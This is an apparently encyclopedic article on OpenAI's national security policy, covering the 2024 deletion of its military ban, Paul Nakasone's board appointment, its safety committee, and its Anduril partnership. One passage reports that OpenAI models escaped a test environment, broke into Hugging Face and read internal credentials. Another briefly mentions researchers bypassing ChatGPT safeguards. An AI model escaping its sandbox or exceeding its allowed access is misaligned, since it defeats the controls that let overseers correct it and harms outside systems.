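# OpenAI's national security policy and government partnerships, 2024 to 2025

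## The removal of the military ban in January 2024

OpenAI, founded in 2015, is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of large language models, which generate ChatGPT's text. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In its early years of selling access to its models, it barred military use, at least on paper. It began to reverse that position in January 2024, when it deleted three words from the web page stating the ban, and in June 2025 it reached an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million.

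The web page contains OpenAI's usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with its models. Other developers publish similar rules. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers make the rules legally binding on customers by including them in terms of service or licenses, and can limit or close the account of anyone who breaks them. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. Each developer alone decides what uses are acceptable, so OpenAI could drop a prohibition immediately and without outside approval.

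OpenAI's global affairs team handles public policy and government relations, which includes explaining such decisions to governments. Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, did much of the explaining in January 2024.

Microsoft had invested a reported $13 billion in OpenAI, according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), and it sold OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud computing business. Customers who bought them there agreed to Microsoft's terms of service. Contracts between developers and cloud companies often contain their own use restrictions, but Klyman could not establish how much they alter the developer's published policy.

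### What OpenAI deleted and what it kept

The February 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) prohibited activities including generating malware, violating people's privacy, "high risk government decision-making" and "activity that has high risk of physical harm". Examples in the last category included "weapons development" and "military and warfare".

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI replaced its list of prohibited uses with four universal rules, plus separate rules for people who build products on its models and for those who market custom chatbots in its GPT Store. The second universal rule, as quoted by the website WiredWhite, is "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others", and its examples include using the service to "develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property".

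OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare". The four universal rules also omit the heading on high-risk government decisions, which attracted much less notice. The weapons ban stayed, and its wording became slightly broader, since the old example covered only developing weapons and the new one also covers using them. Some press reports got this wrong. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed its prohibitions on both military use and weapons development, though the same article quotes the company's statement that its policy does not allow customers to develop weapons. The surviving ban was unusual for the industry, as Klyman found explicit restrictions on weapons in only 7 of the 30 policies.

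### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. In its changelog entry for January 10, the company said it had updated the rules "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Bai (2024) logged the rewrite in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, written for a project that tracks companies' terms, and described the new rules for custom chatbots in some detail but did not mention the military. The change became news when The Intercept published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

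Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, at first gave The Intercept an explanation much like the changelog's. Felix wrote that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply" because everyday users could now build their own chatbots, and cited "Don't harm others" as a principle that was easy to grasp. Felix declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

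Felix gave a different reason in a later email, saying that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. By January 14, the company had sent the press a fuller explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) includes this statement, in which OpenAI said that it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software and that it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses covered this work.

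Makanju made the same argument two days later at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), Makanju said the old rule was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and that many people thought it ruled out uses "very much aligned with what we want to see in the world". Makanju's two examples were the DARPA work and preventing suicide among veterans, though OpenAI had held only initial talks with the government about the latter. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), Makanju also said in the interview that Washington had not asked OpenAI to limit its cooperation with foreign militaries, but that the company was focusing on American security agencies because "democracies need to be in the lead on this technology".

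The DARPA explanation for this deletion is much more believable than the readability one, since "military and warfare" was already easy to understand. The dates also support it. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that it would take part in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build tools that find and fix software flaws automatically. For five months, the company was helping a Defense Department agency while its published policy barred customers from military use. OpenAI had good reason to resolve this inconsistency, but it could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity, and perhaps another for health care. Neither Felix nor Makanju explained why the whole term had to be removed.

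### The objections

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law", and that developing weapons and waging war are both lawful to various extents. OpenAI did introduce the new rules by promising users "flexibility to use our services as you see fit", provided they obeyed the law and did no harm. Khlaaf's reading is sound for military work in general but seems overstated for weapons, because the second universal rule bars developing or using them whether or not the law permits it.

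Khlaaf also worried that because language models invented facts and reproduced biases, using them in war would make operations less precise and kill more civilians. The Defense Department's leadership shared part of this concern. In November 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks told reporters that most commercial AI systems were not mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles, The Washington Times reported, even though the department had found more than 180 cases where generative AI could be useful. Hicks was judging the models of 2023, and concerns about reliability weaken as models improve.

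Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the move from "military and warfare" to "weapons" would let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon, including command and control, while denying any part in the weapon itself. She called that idea "disingenuous", and her objection applies however good the models are. The war in Ukraine already offered an example in software that would not normally be called a weapon but does a good part of the work of aiming one. According to Semafor, the Ukrainian software analyzes large amounts of data and rapidly notifies artillery crews of nearby Russian targets, which lets them fire much faster.

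The same problem came up two years later in a Defense Department trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's openly released models to turn spoken commands into digital ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said in February 2026 that the use would have to comply with the company's usage policies. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military rules, discusses the trial in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. Shoker argues that compliance depends on whether one treats the model in isolation or as part of the weapon system, and that the policy can be read either way. Shoker thinks this vagueness is deliberate and preserves the leadership's options. Shoker cites no internal document for that claim, but the ambiguity is clear from the policy's text.

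Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected that the new language was vague and raised questions about enforcement. Myers West also found the timing notable, given the use of AI systems for targeting in Gaza. The enforcement complaint also applies to the old rule. In spring 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets maps and satellite pictures for the military, spoke publicly about using something like ChatGPT to help its analysts. When The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce its ban in such a case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. The rule that critics wanted to keep was clear, but nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had ever applied it to a military user.

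### The Defense Department's tests through Microsoft

In March 2026, Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Defense Department had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023, while the ban was in force. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarizes the account. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and that Microsoft's terms applied to it. The spokesperson did not say when the Defense Department gained access, but added that the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft immediately answered Gizmodo's questions.

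Microsoft's reply confirms that the route existed, but the account of the testing still rests on unnamed sources. If those sources are right, the old ban may have covered only customers who bought directly from OpenAI. The testing would not necessarily have broken any rules, since the department would have been using the models under Microsoft's terms, and it is not publicly known whether those terms included any of OpenAI's restriction.

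Other signs suggest that the ban did not prevent all military use. A DARPA program manager said in October 2023 that DARPA-funded researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained bomb-making instructions. In January 2024, The Intercept found custom chatbots on OpenAI's site that suggested military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork.

This makes the deletion look like a smaller change in what the military could obtain. It mattered more for OpenAI, which could now deal with the Defense Department directly. The military could also still get OpenAI's models through Microsoft. In August 2024, Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir partnered to offer AI services built around GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024).

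### The later versions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, 2025, made national security a restricted category again, four months after the company signed its Defense Department agreement. That version bars use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". It also bars the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones, and the automation of high-stakes national security decisions without human review. As in January 2024, the changelog does not describe the specific changes. Its entry for this version mentions only a universal set of policies across OpenAI's products.

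OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, extends the approval requirement to law enforcement. Under the policy, OpenAI may exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions" case by case, after considering the partner's identity, proposed use, safeguards and compliance commitments. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Some limits still apply to national security customers regardless, including human judgment over the use of force and a prohibition on mass domestic surveillance, both from principles that OpenAI published in July 2026. Express permissions in existing contracts continue to apply, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

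This default is closer to the old ban than to the rules of January 2024, because a military user without OpenAI's approval is again in breach. But the February 2023 text had no procedure for exceptions, whereas permission for military use now depends almost entirely on one that OpenAI runs itself, under terms the public may never see. The company has also begun to treat the public page as only part of its safeguards. In a letter on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) described its policy restrictions as rules for "commercial users". In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company faulted rival laboratories for having "relied primarily on usage policies" in national security work, and claimed that its own mix of contract terms, technical controls and security-cleared staff protects better.

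### Four uses under three wordings

Suppose a Defense Department office buys access directly from OpenAI and wants to use a model for four jobs. The table gives a plain reading of each text.

| Use | Before January 10, 2024 | From January 10, 2024 | From November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement paperwork | Unclear | Allowed | Needs approval, and an exception if the purchase is weapons |
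| Finding software bugs | Unclear | Allowed with the system owner's permission; otherwise unclear | Needs approval, and an exception for breaking into someone else's system |
| Translating intercepted messages | Probably off limits | Unclear | Needs approval; off limits for mass domestic surveillance |
| Ranking targets | Off limits | Unclear | Needs approval and human judgment; unclear whether the weapons ban also applies |

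The oldest wording was grammatically ambiguous. It listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. If OpenAI meant that all military activity carries such a risk, the policy forbade even filling in purchase orders. If it meant only dangerous military activity, the policy allowed purchase orders and looking for bugs in open-source code. Makanju's phrase "blanket prohibition" fits the first reading. OpenAI said it could not tell whether the DARPA work was allowed, which suggests that it had never settled the question.

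After OpenAI removed its ban on military use in January 2024, its policy clearly allowed the military to use its models for paperwork, since none of the four universal rules restricted it. The policy also allowed the military to use them to find software bugs if the software's owner agreed. However, it barred "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system" without specifying whose authorization counted, so it was unclear whether a military hacker could use the models to probe a foreign network with a government's permission but not the owner's.

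It is harder to tell whether the policy allows translating intercepted messages. The universal rules mention privacy only as an example of obeying the law, and an interception may be lawful. Yet OpenAI's statement to Engadget listed "communications surveillance" among the uses its policy did not allow. The phrase is not in the four universal rules, so it presumably belongs to the rules for particular services. Even then, it is unclear whether translating messages that another agency collected counts as surveillance.

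Target ranking is the clearest example of Suchman's point. A model that ranks targets for a commander does not build or fire a weapon. The January 2024 text prohibits this use if "use weapons" covers the whole process leading to a strike, but arguably allows it if the phrase covers only the last step. The 2026 text also prohibits weapons use, but it does not list which restrictions OpenAI can lift for an approved partner, and the principles OpenAI published in July 2026 leave targeting open to case-by-case review. An officer relying only on the public page would therefore have to ask OpenAI whether target ranking is allowed.

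## Paul Nakasone's appointment to the board in June 2024

On June 13, 2024, five months after dropping its ban on military use, OpenAI announced that Paul Nakasone had joined its board of directors. Nakasone, a retired US Army general, had until that February led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations in cyberspace. He was leading the Army's part of Cyber Command when President Trump picked him for both jobs in 2018, and he kept them under President Biden, according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). He is Cyber Command's longest-serving leader. When he joined OpenAI's board, he was already the founding director of a national defense institute at Vanderbilt University.

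In the announcement, OpenAI (2024) said that Nakasone's "first priority" would be to join the Safety and Security Committee, which the board had created 16 days earlier.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board formed the committee on May 28, 2024, to make recommendations on what OpenAI (2024) called "critical safety and security decisions". Its first task was to review the company's safeguards within 90 days and report to the full board. OpenAI would then publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee, which also included directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security, also joined, so six of the first nine members worked for the company whose safeguards they were reviewing.

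OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, a year-old unit working on the long-term risks of AI, less than two weeks before launching the committee, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024). Both of the team's leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left the company. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to new products. The Associated Press reported that the committee replaced the team, but the team had done research, which a committee of directors and managers could review but not continue. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups.

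After the committee's 90-day review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on September 16, named four members: Nakasone, D'Angelo, Seligman and a new chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board in August. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer on the committee. Besides giving advice, the committee could now, "along with the full board", delay the launch of a model until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. In a paper for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the authority to delay a release as the committee's own, without mentioning the full board.

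When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, now called OpenAI Group. The committee stayed with the Foundation. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general, whose office reviewed the change, secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter sat only on the Foundation's board, but Nakasone and the other directors also sat on OpenAI Group's, so they were overseeing a business they helped direct.

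In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and met no resistance. It had also held up other models by requesting more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the reorganization, welcomed this but pointed out that nobody outside knows when or why the committee used its power. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had any staff of its own.

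In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and whose public position was much more pessimistic, joined the committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% over three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A month later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and other bodies. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

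### Two meanings of "security"

OpenAI gave two reasons for appointing Nakasone. The first was to help protect the supercomputers that train its models, its customers' data and its model weights from increasingly sophisticated attackers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without OpenAI's permission or safeguards. The second was to help the company understand how AI could detect and respond to cyberattacks, including those on hospitals, schools and banks.

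Both reasons concern the security of computer systems, starting with OpenAI's own, and neither involves working for the military or the intelligence agencies. But Nakasone had spent his career on national security, and the announcement did not distinguish between the two. OpenAI wrote that at the NSA he was responsible for "safeguarding the United States' digital infrastructure" and advancing the country's cyber defenses. This is accurate but omits the interception of foreign communications, for which the agency is best known. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) credited him with "cybersecurity and national security expertise".

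The two kinds of security overlap. A foreign intelligence service's theft of OpenAI's weights would hurt the company and probably the United States, and someone who has spent years fighting such services knows how they work. But how well a company guards its weights is separate from whether it sells to the military, and an expert in protecting networks has no special authority on whether a model should help choose targets.

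Since the reorganization, the distinction may also have legal consequences. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the directors of OpenAI Group may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide "safety and security issues". If a Defense Department contract counts as such an issue, Nakasone and the other directors must ignore those interests when deciding on it. They may consider them if "security" means only the protection of models and systems. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The coalition has asked the company to reveal whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

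### Snowden's objection

Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013 and has lived in Russia since, attacked the appointment the next morning. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote on X, in a post quoted in Roytburg's *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director on its board* (2024). He said there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board and called the choice a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He did not state the reason but presumably meant surveillance, since people tell ChatGPT a great deal about their health, work and private lives, and an intelligence agency would find those conversations valuable.

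Snowden offered no evidence that OpenAI had given or planned to give the NSA anything, and he exposed the agency's programs five years before Nakasone became its director. Nakasone's own record is more relevant. In January 2023 he publicly urged Congress to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The government also collects messages that Americans exchange with those targets. Civil liberties groups wanted officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages, but Congress renewed the law in April 2024 without that requirement.

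Any NSA director would probably have defended Section 702, and doing so is very different from secretly passing a company's data to the government. A board seat also doesn't give the government new legal powers, since an agency that can legally demand a company's data can do so no matter who the directors are. A director could still affect how hard the company fights such a demand, or how much surveillance it is willing to support as a supplier. That is a reasonable worry about anyone with Nakasone's background, though there is no public evidence that he has done either.

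Stavroula Pabst raised the second possibility in *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door*, published in Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine generally critical of military spending. Pabst argued that the appointment of a former NSA director suggested OpenAI might not keep its rule against "communications surveillance". She also saw it as another case of the "revolving door" through which senior officials move into companies that sell to their old departments. She cited a report that military and intelligence contracts with large technology firms between 2019 and 2022 had ceilings totaling at least $53 billion. Contracts of that size show why a company might want a well-connected director, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose Nakasone.

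### The case for a cyber defense expert

OpenAI's stated reason is fairly plausible without assuming a hidden motive. A company with valuable model weights is an obvious target for foreign governments, and few people have more experience with those governments' hackers than a former head of Cyber Command and the NSA. According to Lennon's *OpenAI Appoints Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone to Board of Directors*, the NSA under Nakasone also set up two bodies relevant to OpenAI's needs: an unclassified Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and an Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which the agency announced in September 2023.

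The committee's membership strengthens the case. In September 2024 the other members were a machine learning professor, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former general counsel of Sony. Nakasone was the only member with experience of defending large networks against states.

OpenAI could have hired people with such expertise as advisers without giving them a board vote, and to some extent it already had. When the board formed the committee, the company said it would consult former cybersecurity officials, including Rob Joyce, who had led the NSA's cybersecurity work under Nakasone. Unlike an adviser, a director can vote to delay a launch or replace the chief executive, so a board seat makes sense if OpenAI wanted security concerns to carry weight against commercial ones.

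It is hard to tell how much difference Nakasone has made. After the 90-day review, OpenAI said it was further restricting the flow of information inside the company and hiring more people for its round-the-clock security teams. It did not say which members had proposed which changes. In July 2026 the company disclosed that some of its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Not For Private Gain recounts, the models also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

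The 2024 announcement did not mention this kind of intruder. The incident makes security expertise on the board look more necessary, but also shows that having it there was not enough. It is not publicly known whether Nakasone or the rest of the committee knew about earlier escapes, though OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

### Nakasone's later statements and positions

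At an Aspen Institute conference in California on March 2, 2026, Nakasone said the Pentagon's recent decision to declare Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, a "supply chain risk" was "just not right". By then, OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems. Nakasone wanted every developer of large language models to work with the government. "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," he said, according to Axios' *"Not a supply chain risk"* (2026).

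He was defending a rival against the Pentagon, which had just become a bigger customer of his own company, so he was evidently not just repeating the department's position. But he was also arguing for closer ties between AI companies and the government, which is roughly what Pabst had feared.

Nakasone said that the government's surveillance powers must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and certain presidential orders. OpenAI cites largely the same authorities in its 2026 agreement with the department. He also said lawmakers should think harder about how to monitor military uses of AI. He said Americans had always distrusted government surveillance and "we have to have that trust in us". Nakasone, who had left the NSA two years earlier, explained that "us" meant the agency and the intelligence community.

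Nakasone's promise that the agencies would follow the law will not satisfy someone who shares Snowden's view, because many critics of Section 702 object to what the law allows.

Nakasone still sat on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain's list of directors. His committee membership is harder to confirm. OpenAI listed him as a member in September 2024, and nothing public suggests that he has left, but *Our structure*, OpenAI's account of its governance, does not name the committee's members. The Foundation named only Kolter and Christiano when it announced Christiano's appointment.

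### Influence on government contracts

OpenAI has won several government contracts since Nakasone joined, including one from U.S. Cyber Command, which he used to lead. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the command had a $3.5 million contract with the company for "AI platform training", which was active in March 2026. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had done anything to limit a real or apparent conflict of interest involving Nakasone, and got no reply. Poulson presents no evidence that Nakasone helped win the contract or discussed it with his former colleagues.

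The Washington Times (2025) called Nakasone a "facilitator for collaboration between the spies and AI makers" but gave no example of anything he facilitated. The article also names Katrina Mulligan, who was then running OpenAI's projects with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and had worked for the Army and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so OpenAI had other people with government experience to do this work. Not For Private Gain found commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors, but not for Nakasone.

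None of this rules out informal influence. Board discussions are private, and a former commander can help a company's salespeople without calling anyone himself. The public record does not settle the matter. Contracts did follow the appointment, but that is weak evidence of influence because the government was also buying from OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI could make Nakasone's appointment easier to judge by publishing any rules that keep him out of decisions about his former agencies. Christiano, who kept a job at the government's AI testing center, is a partial precedent. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI. Nakasone's case differs because he had left government before he joined the board.

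OpenAI has since been much more open about hiring a former official for national security work. In November 2026, it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to the new post of Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. His duties include helping OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need, a task the company did not mention when it appointed Nakasone.

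## The October 2024 framework and the Anduril partnership

By October 2024, OpenAI was looking for military customers. Fortune reported on October 17 that OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies quickly, in the hope of winning Defense Department work. The department then had 83 active contracts for generative AI work, each worth between $4 million and $60 million. None named OpenAI, though the company may have been working under other contractors.

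A week later, on October 24, OpenAI explained which national security work it would accept and why. The White House released President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, the first of its kind, the same day. The memorandum encouraged agencies to use AI to keep an edge over foreign adversaries while deploying it safely, according to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*. *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security* (OpenAI, 2024) called the memorandum "an important step forward" and agreed that the country needed more chips, electricity and data centers.

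### The four values and the review

OpenAI wrote that it had spent several months developing a framework for judging possible partnerships, guided by four values:

- Democratic values: AI should promote freedom, protect individual rights and foster innovation.
- Safety: AI should protect people from harm, and OpenAI evaluates every potential application with that aim.
- Responsibility: AI should serve the common good, and nobody may use it to cause harm or infringe on basic rights.
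- Accountability: every AI application needs outside scrutiny, ethical standards and clear rules for its use, above all when the users are governments or security agencies.

The company's Product Policy and National Security teams lead a formal review that checks each proposed use against these values and the usage policies. OpenAI did not publish the criteria that reviewers apply, so outsiders cannot tell what happens when the values conflict. They conflict quite easily, since OpenAI suggests in the same post that AI can help "deter adversaries", and deterrence usually works by threatening the kind of harm that the responsibility value rules out.

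OpenAI's examples avoid this difficulty. The company was already working with DARPA on cyber defense and with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience, and the US Agency for International Development was using ChatGPT to cut paperwork. OpenAI said it might also help with scientific research, logistics, translation and summarization, or with studying and reducing civilian harm. The post gives no example of a use that OpenAI had refused or found hard to decide on. It also doesn't mention that models make mistakes, which had been one of Khlaaf's main objections in January.

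### The people behind the policy

Katrina Mulligan joined OpenAI in February 2024, a month after the company removed its ban on military use, according to Burke's *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (2026). She became OpenAI's first head of national security policy and partnerships. She had been chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army and, before that, the second-ranking official in the Defense Department's special operations office, according to Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*.

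In UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), Mulligan described her work as designing guardrails, structuring agreements with the Defense Department and negotiating their terms. If the division of work was similar in 2024, the people who helped decide whether a use was acceptable were also negotiating with the customer. Their reviews could still be useful, but this overlap would be a good reason to have someone else check them.

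Sasha Baker joined OpenAI in August 2024 as head of national security policy. She had been acting under secretary of defense for policy, one of the Defense Department's most senior civilian posts. OpenAI hired her to create a national security policy team, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in MindBlog's *The Future of Warfare* (2024). Bloomberg (2024) reported that Kate Waters, a National Security Council spokeswoman who had handled communications on China, joined OpenAI's communications team in September 2024.

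Chris Lehane came from political campaigning and corporate lobbying. He had worked in the Clinton White House and run policy and communications at Airbnb. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, Lehane helped him return as chief executive. Lehane took his first staff job at OpenAI in April 2024 as vice president of public works, when Makanju still led global affairs. By October he was vice president of global policy, and he later became chief global affairs officer.

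Burke counts more than a dozen such hires from both parties and argues that OpenAI made them to win defense contracts. The article misdates the Anduril partnership by six months, so its chronology needs checking, but the hires' biographies are on record. Burke's explanation for the hiring is plausible, although a company that sincerely wanted to write good rules for military use would need many of the same people.

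### The argument from democratic leadership

The October post and the interviews its staff gave contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: AI can strengthen democracy or undermine it.

Premise 2: Democracies should therefore lead in developing AI.

Premise 3: Leading includes using AI for defense.

Premise 4: OpenAI's safeguards keep that use acceptable.

Conclusion: OpenAI should work with the national security agencies of the United States and its allies.

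Few people would deny the first premise, which applies within democracies as well as between them and their rivals. A democratic government can use AI against its own citizens, perhaps legally. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that American agencies can legally buy personal information from data brokers, and that using AI to analyze huge amounts of it could amount to mass surveillance. So the premise supports limiting every government's use of AI at least as well as it supports democracies leading in AI.

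The second premise depends on what "democratic" means. Lehane told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election*, that everything came down to whether "democratic AI" would prevail over "autocratic AI". He compared the moment to the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which built the world's financial system around the dollar. He put the United States at the center, followed by its closest intelligence partners, then NATO and America's Asian partners, and finally "swing states" in Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere that would have to choose between the United States and China. This sorts countries by whose technology they buy, so an absolute monarchy could join the democratic side by building on American models.

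Lehane had made a stronger claim in April, when Axios quoted him as saying that "if OpenAI succeeds, by definition, [democratic] societies succeed" (*OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"*, 2024). But OpenAI could succeed as a business while democracy got worse, for instance by selling surveillance tools to an elected government.

The case for leading in AI also tends to understate how selective the United States can be about using it. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026) points out that the country still has two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and a military budget larger than China's and Russia's combined. It can probably turn down some uses of AI and remain secure.

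Mulligan has defended the third premise most directly. She told UCLA School of Law that democracies could be the first to build artificial general intelligence and still fall behind in adopting it. She cited surveys that put trust in AI at around 30% in the United States and above 70% in China. However, those figures measure public opinion and are weak evidence of which country's armed forces use AI well. A country can also lead in AI while keeping it out of decisions where an error could kill someone.

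Baker conceded much of the factual basis for this objection in April 2026, when she said that no large language model was foolproof and that wrong decisions could have much greater consequences in defense, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses 'appropriate human judgment' in AI* (2026). She concluded that analysts and soldiers needed training to keep applying their own judgment, but the same risks could equally support delaying some uses.

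The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, because the first three would justify almost any military use. The fourth is also the easiest to attack, since a powerful customer can bargain safeguards away. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that the Defense Department later asked AI companies to allow "all lawful uses", which meant they could not add restrictions of their own. A model's refusals are also a safeguard, and The Intercept (2026) found a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. A department spokesperson replied that the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it was in an earlier one.

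### The Anduril partnership

On December 4, 2024, six weeks after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril Industries. Anduril sells weapons to militaries around the world, as well as software that lets weapons act autonomously. It was OpenAI's first partnership with a commercial weapons maker. The sample uses in the October framework had not included air defense.

OpenAI and Anduril planned to improve the systems that protect American and allied troops from drones. Anduril's systems detect an aircraft, track it and assess whether it is dangerous. The military can then jam its signals, send another drone to intercept it or bring it down in some other way. OpenAI's models were to help mainly with the assessment. The companies would train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations, then explore how the models could combine urgent data quickly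 and reduce the burden on operators, according to the press release in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024).

The models would run with Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting military equipment. An Anduril spokesperson said the models could turn large volumes of battlefield data into something operators could use (Defense One, *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, 2024). Defense One suggested that the work might be connected to Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract for combining such data. The companies did not disclose what they would pay each other.

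OpenAI reconciled the partnership with its weapons ban by stressing that the work was defensive. The companies said that Anduril's other weapons systems would not use OpenAI's technology. But the usage policies contained no exception for defensive weapons. They also prohibited using the service to destroy property, and shooting down a drone destroys property. The Wall Street Journal described the weapons ban as covering "offensive weapons", but the ban did not include the word "offensive".

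OpenAI could have argued that its model only informs an operator, who then decides whether to fire, but Suchman had called that distinction disingenuous in January. Or it could have said that its policy was not meant to prevent the destruction of an attacking drone. That reading is sensible and most people would probably accept it, but it requires someone to decide who the attacker is. OpenAI did not say publicly which reading it had adopted.

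### The employees' objections

Employees began arguing about the partnership on internal forums the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes some of their messages, which The Washington Post reviewed. Some staff doubted that OpenAI could limit the models to use against drones and asked how it would stop the military from using them against crewed aircraft. One accused the company of downplaying what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Others supported the deal.

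The question about crewed aircraft was reasonable because the press release described threats from "both emerging unmanned systems and legacy manned platforms", and Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, spoke of closing gaps in air defense generally. A model that helps operators recognize a hostile drone could presumably also help them recognize a hostile helicopter, and that assessment could lead to someone's death.

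OpenAI's leaders answered that the work was purely defensive, and that democratically elected governments needed access to advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. This exchange was about the second premise, whether helping the American government helps democracy. The leaders did much less to answer the employees' practical question about the fourth premise, which was how OpenAI would keep the models within the agreed use once Anduril had built them into its software.

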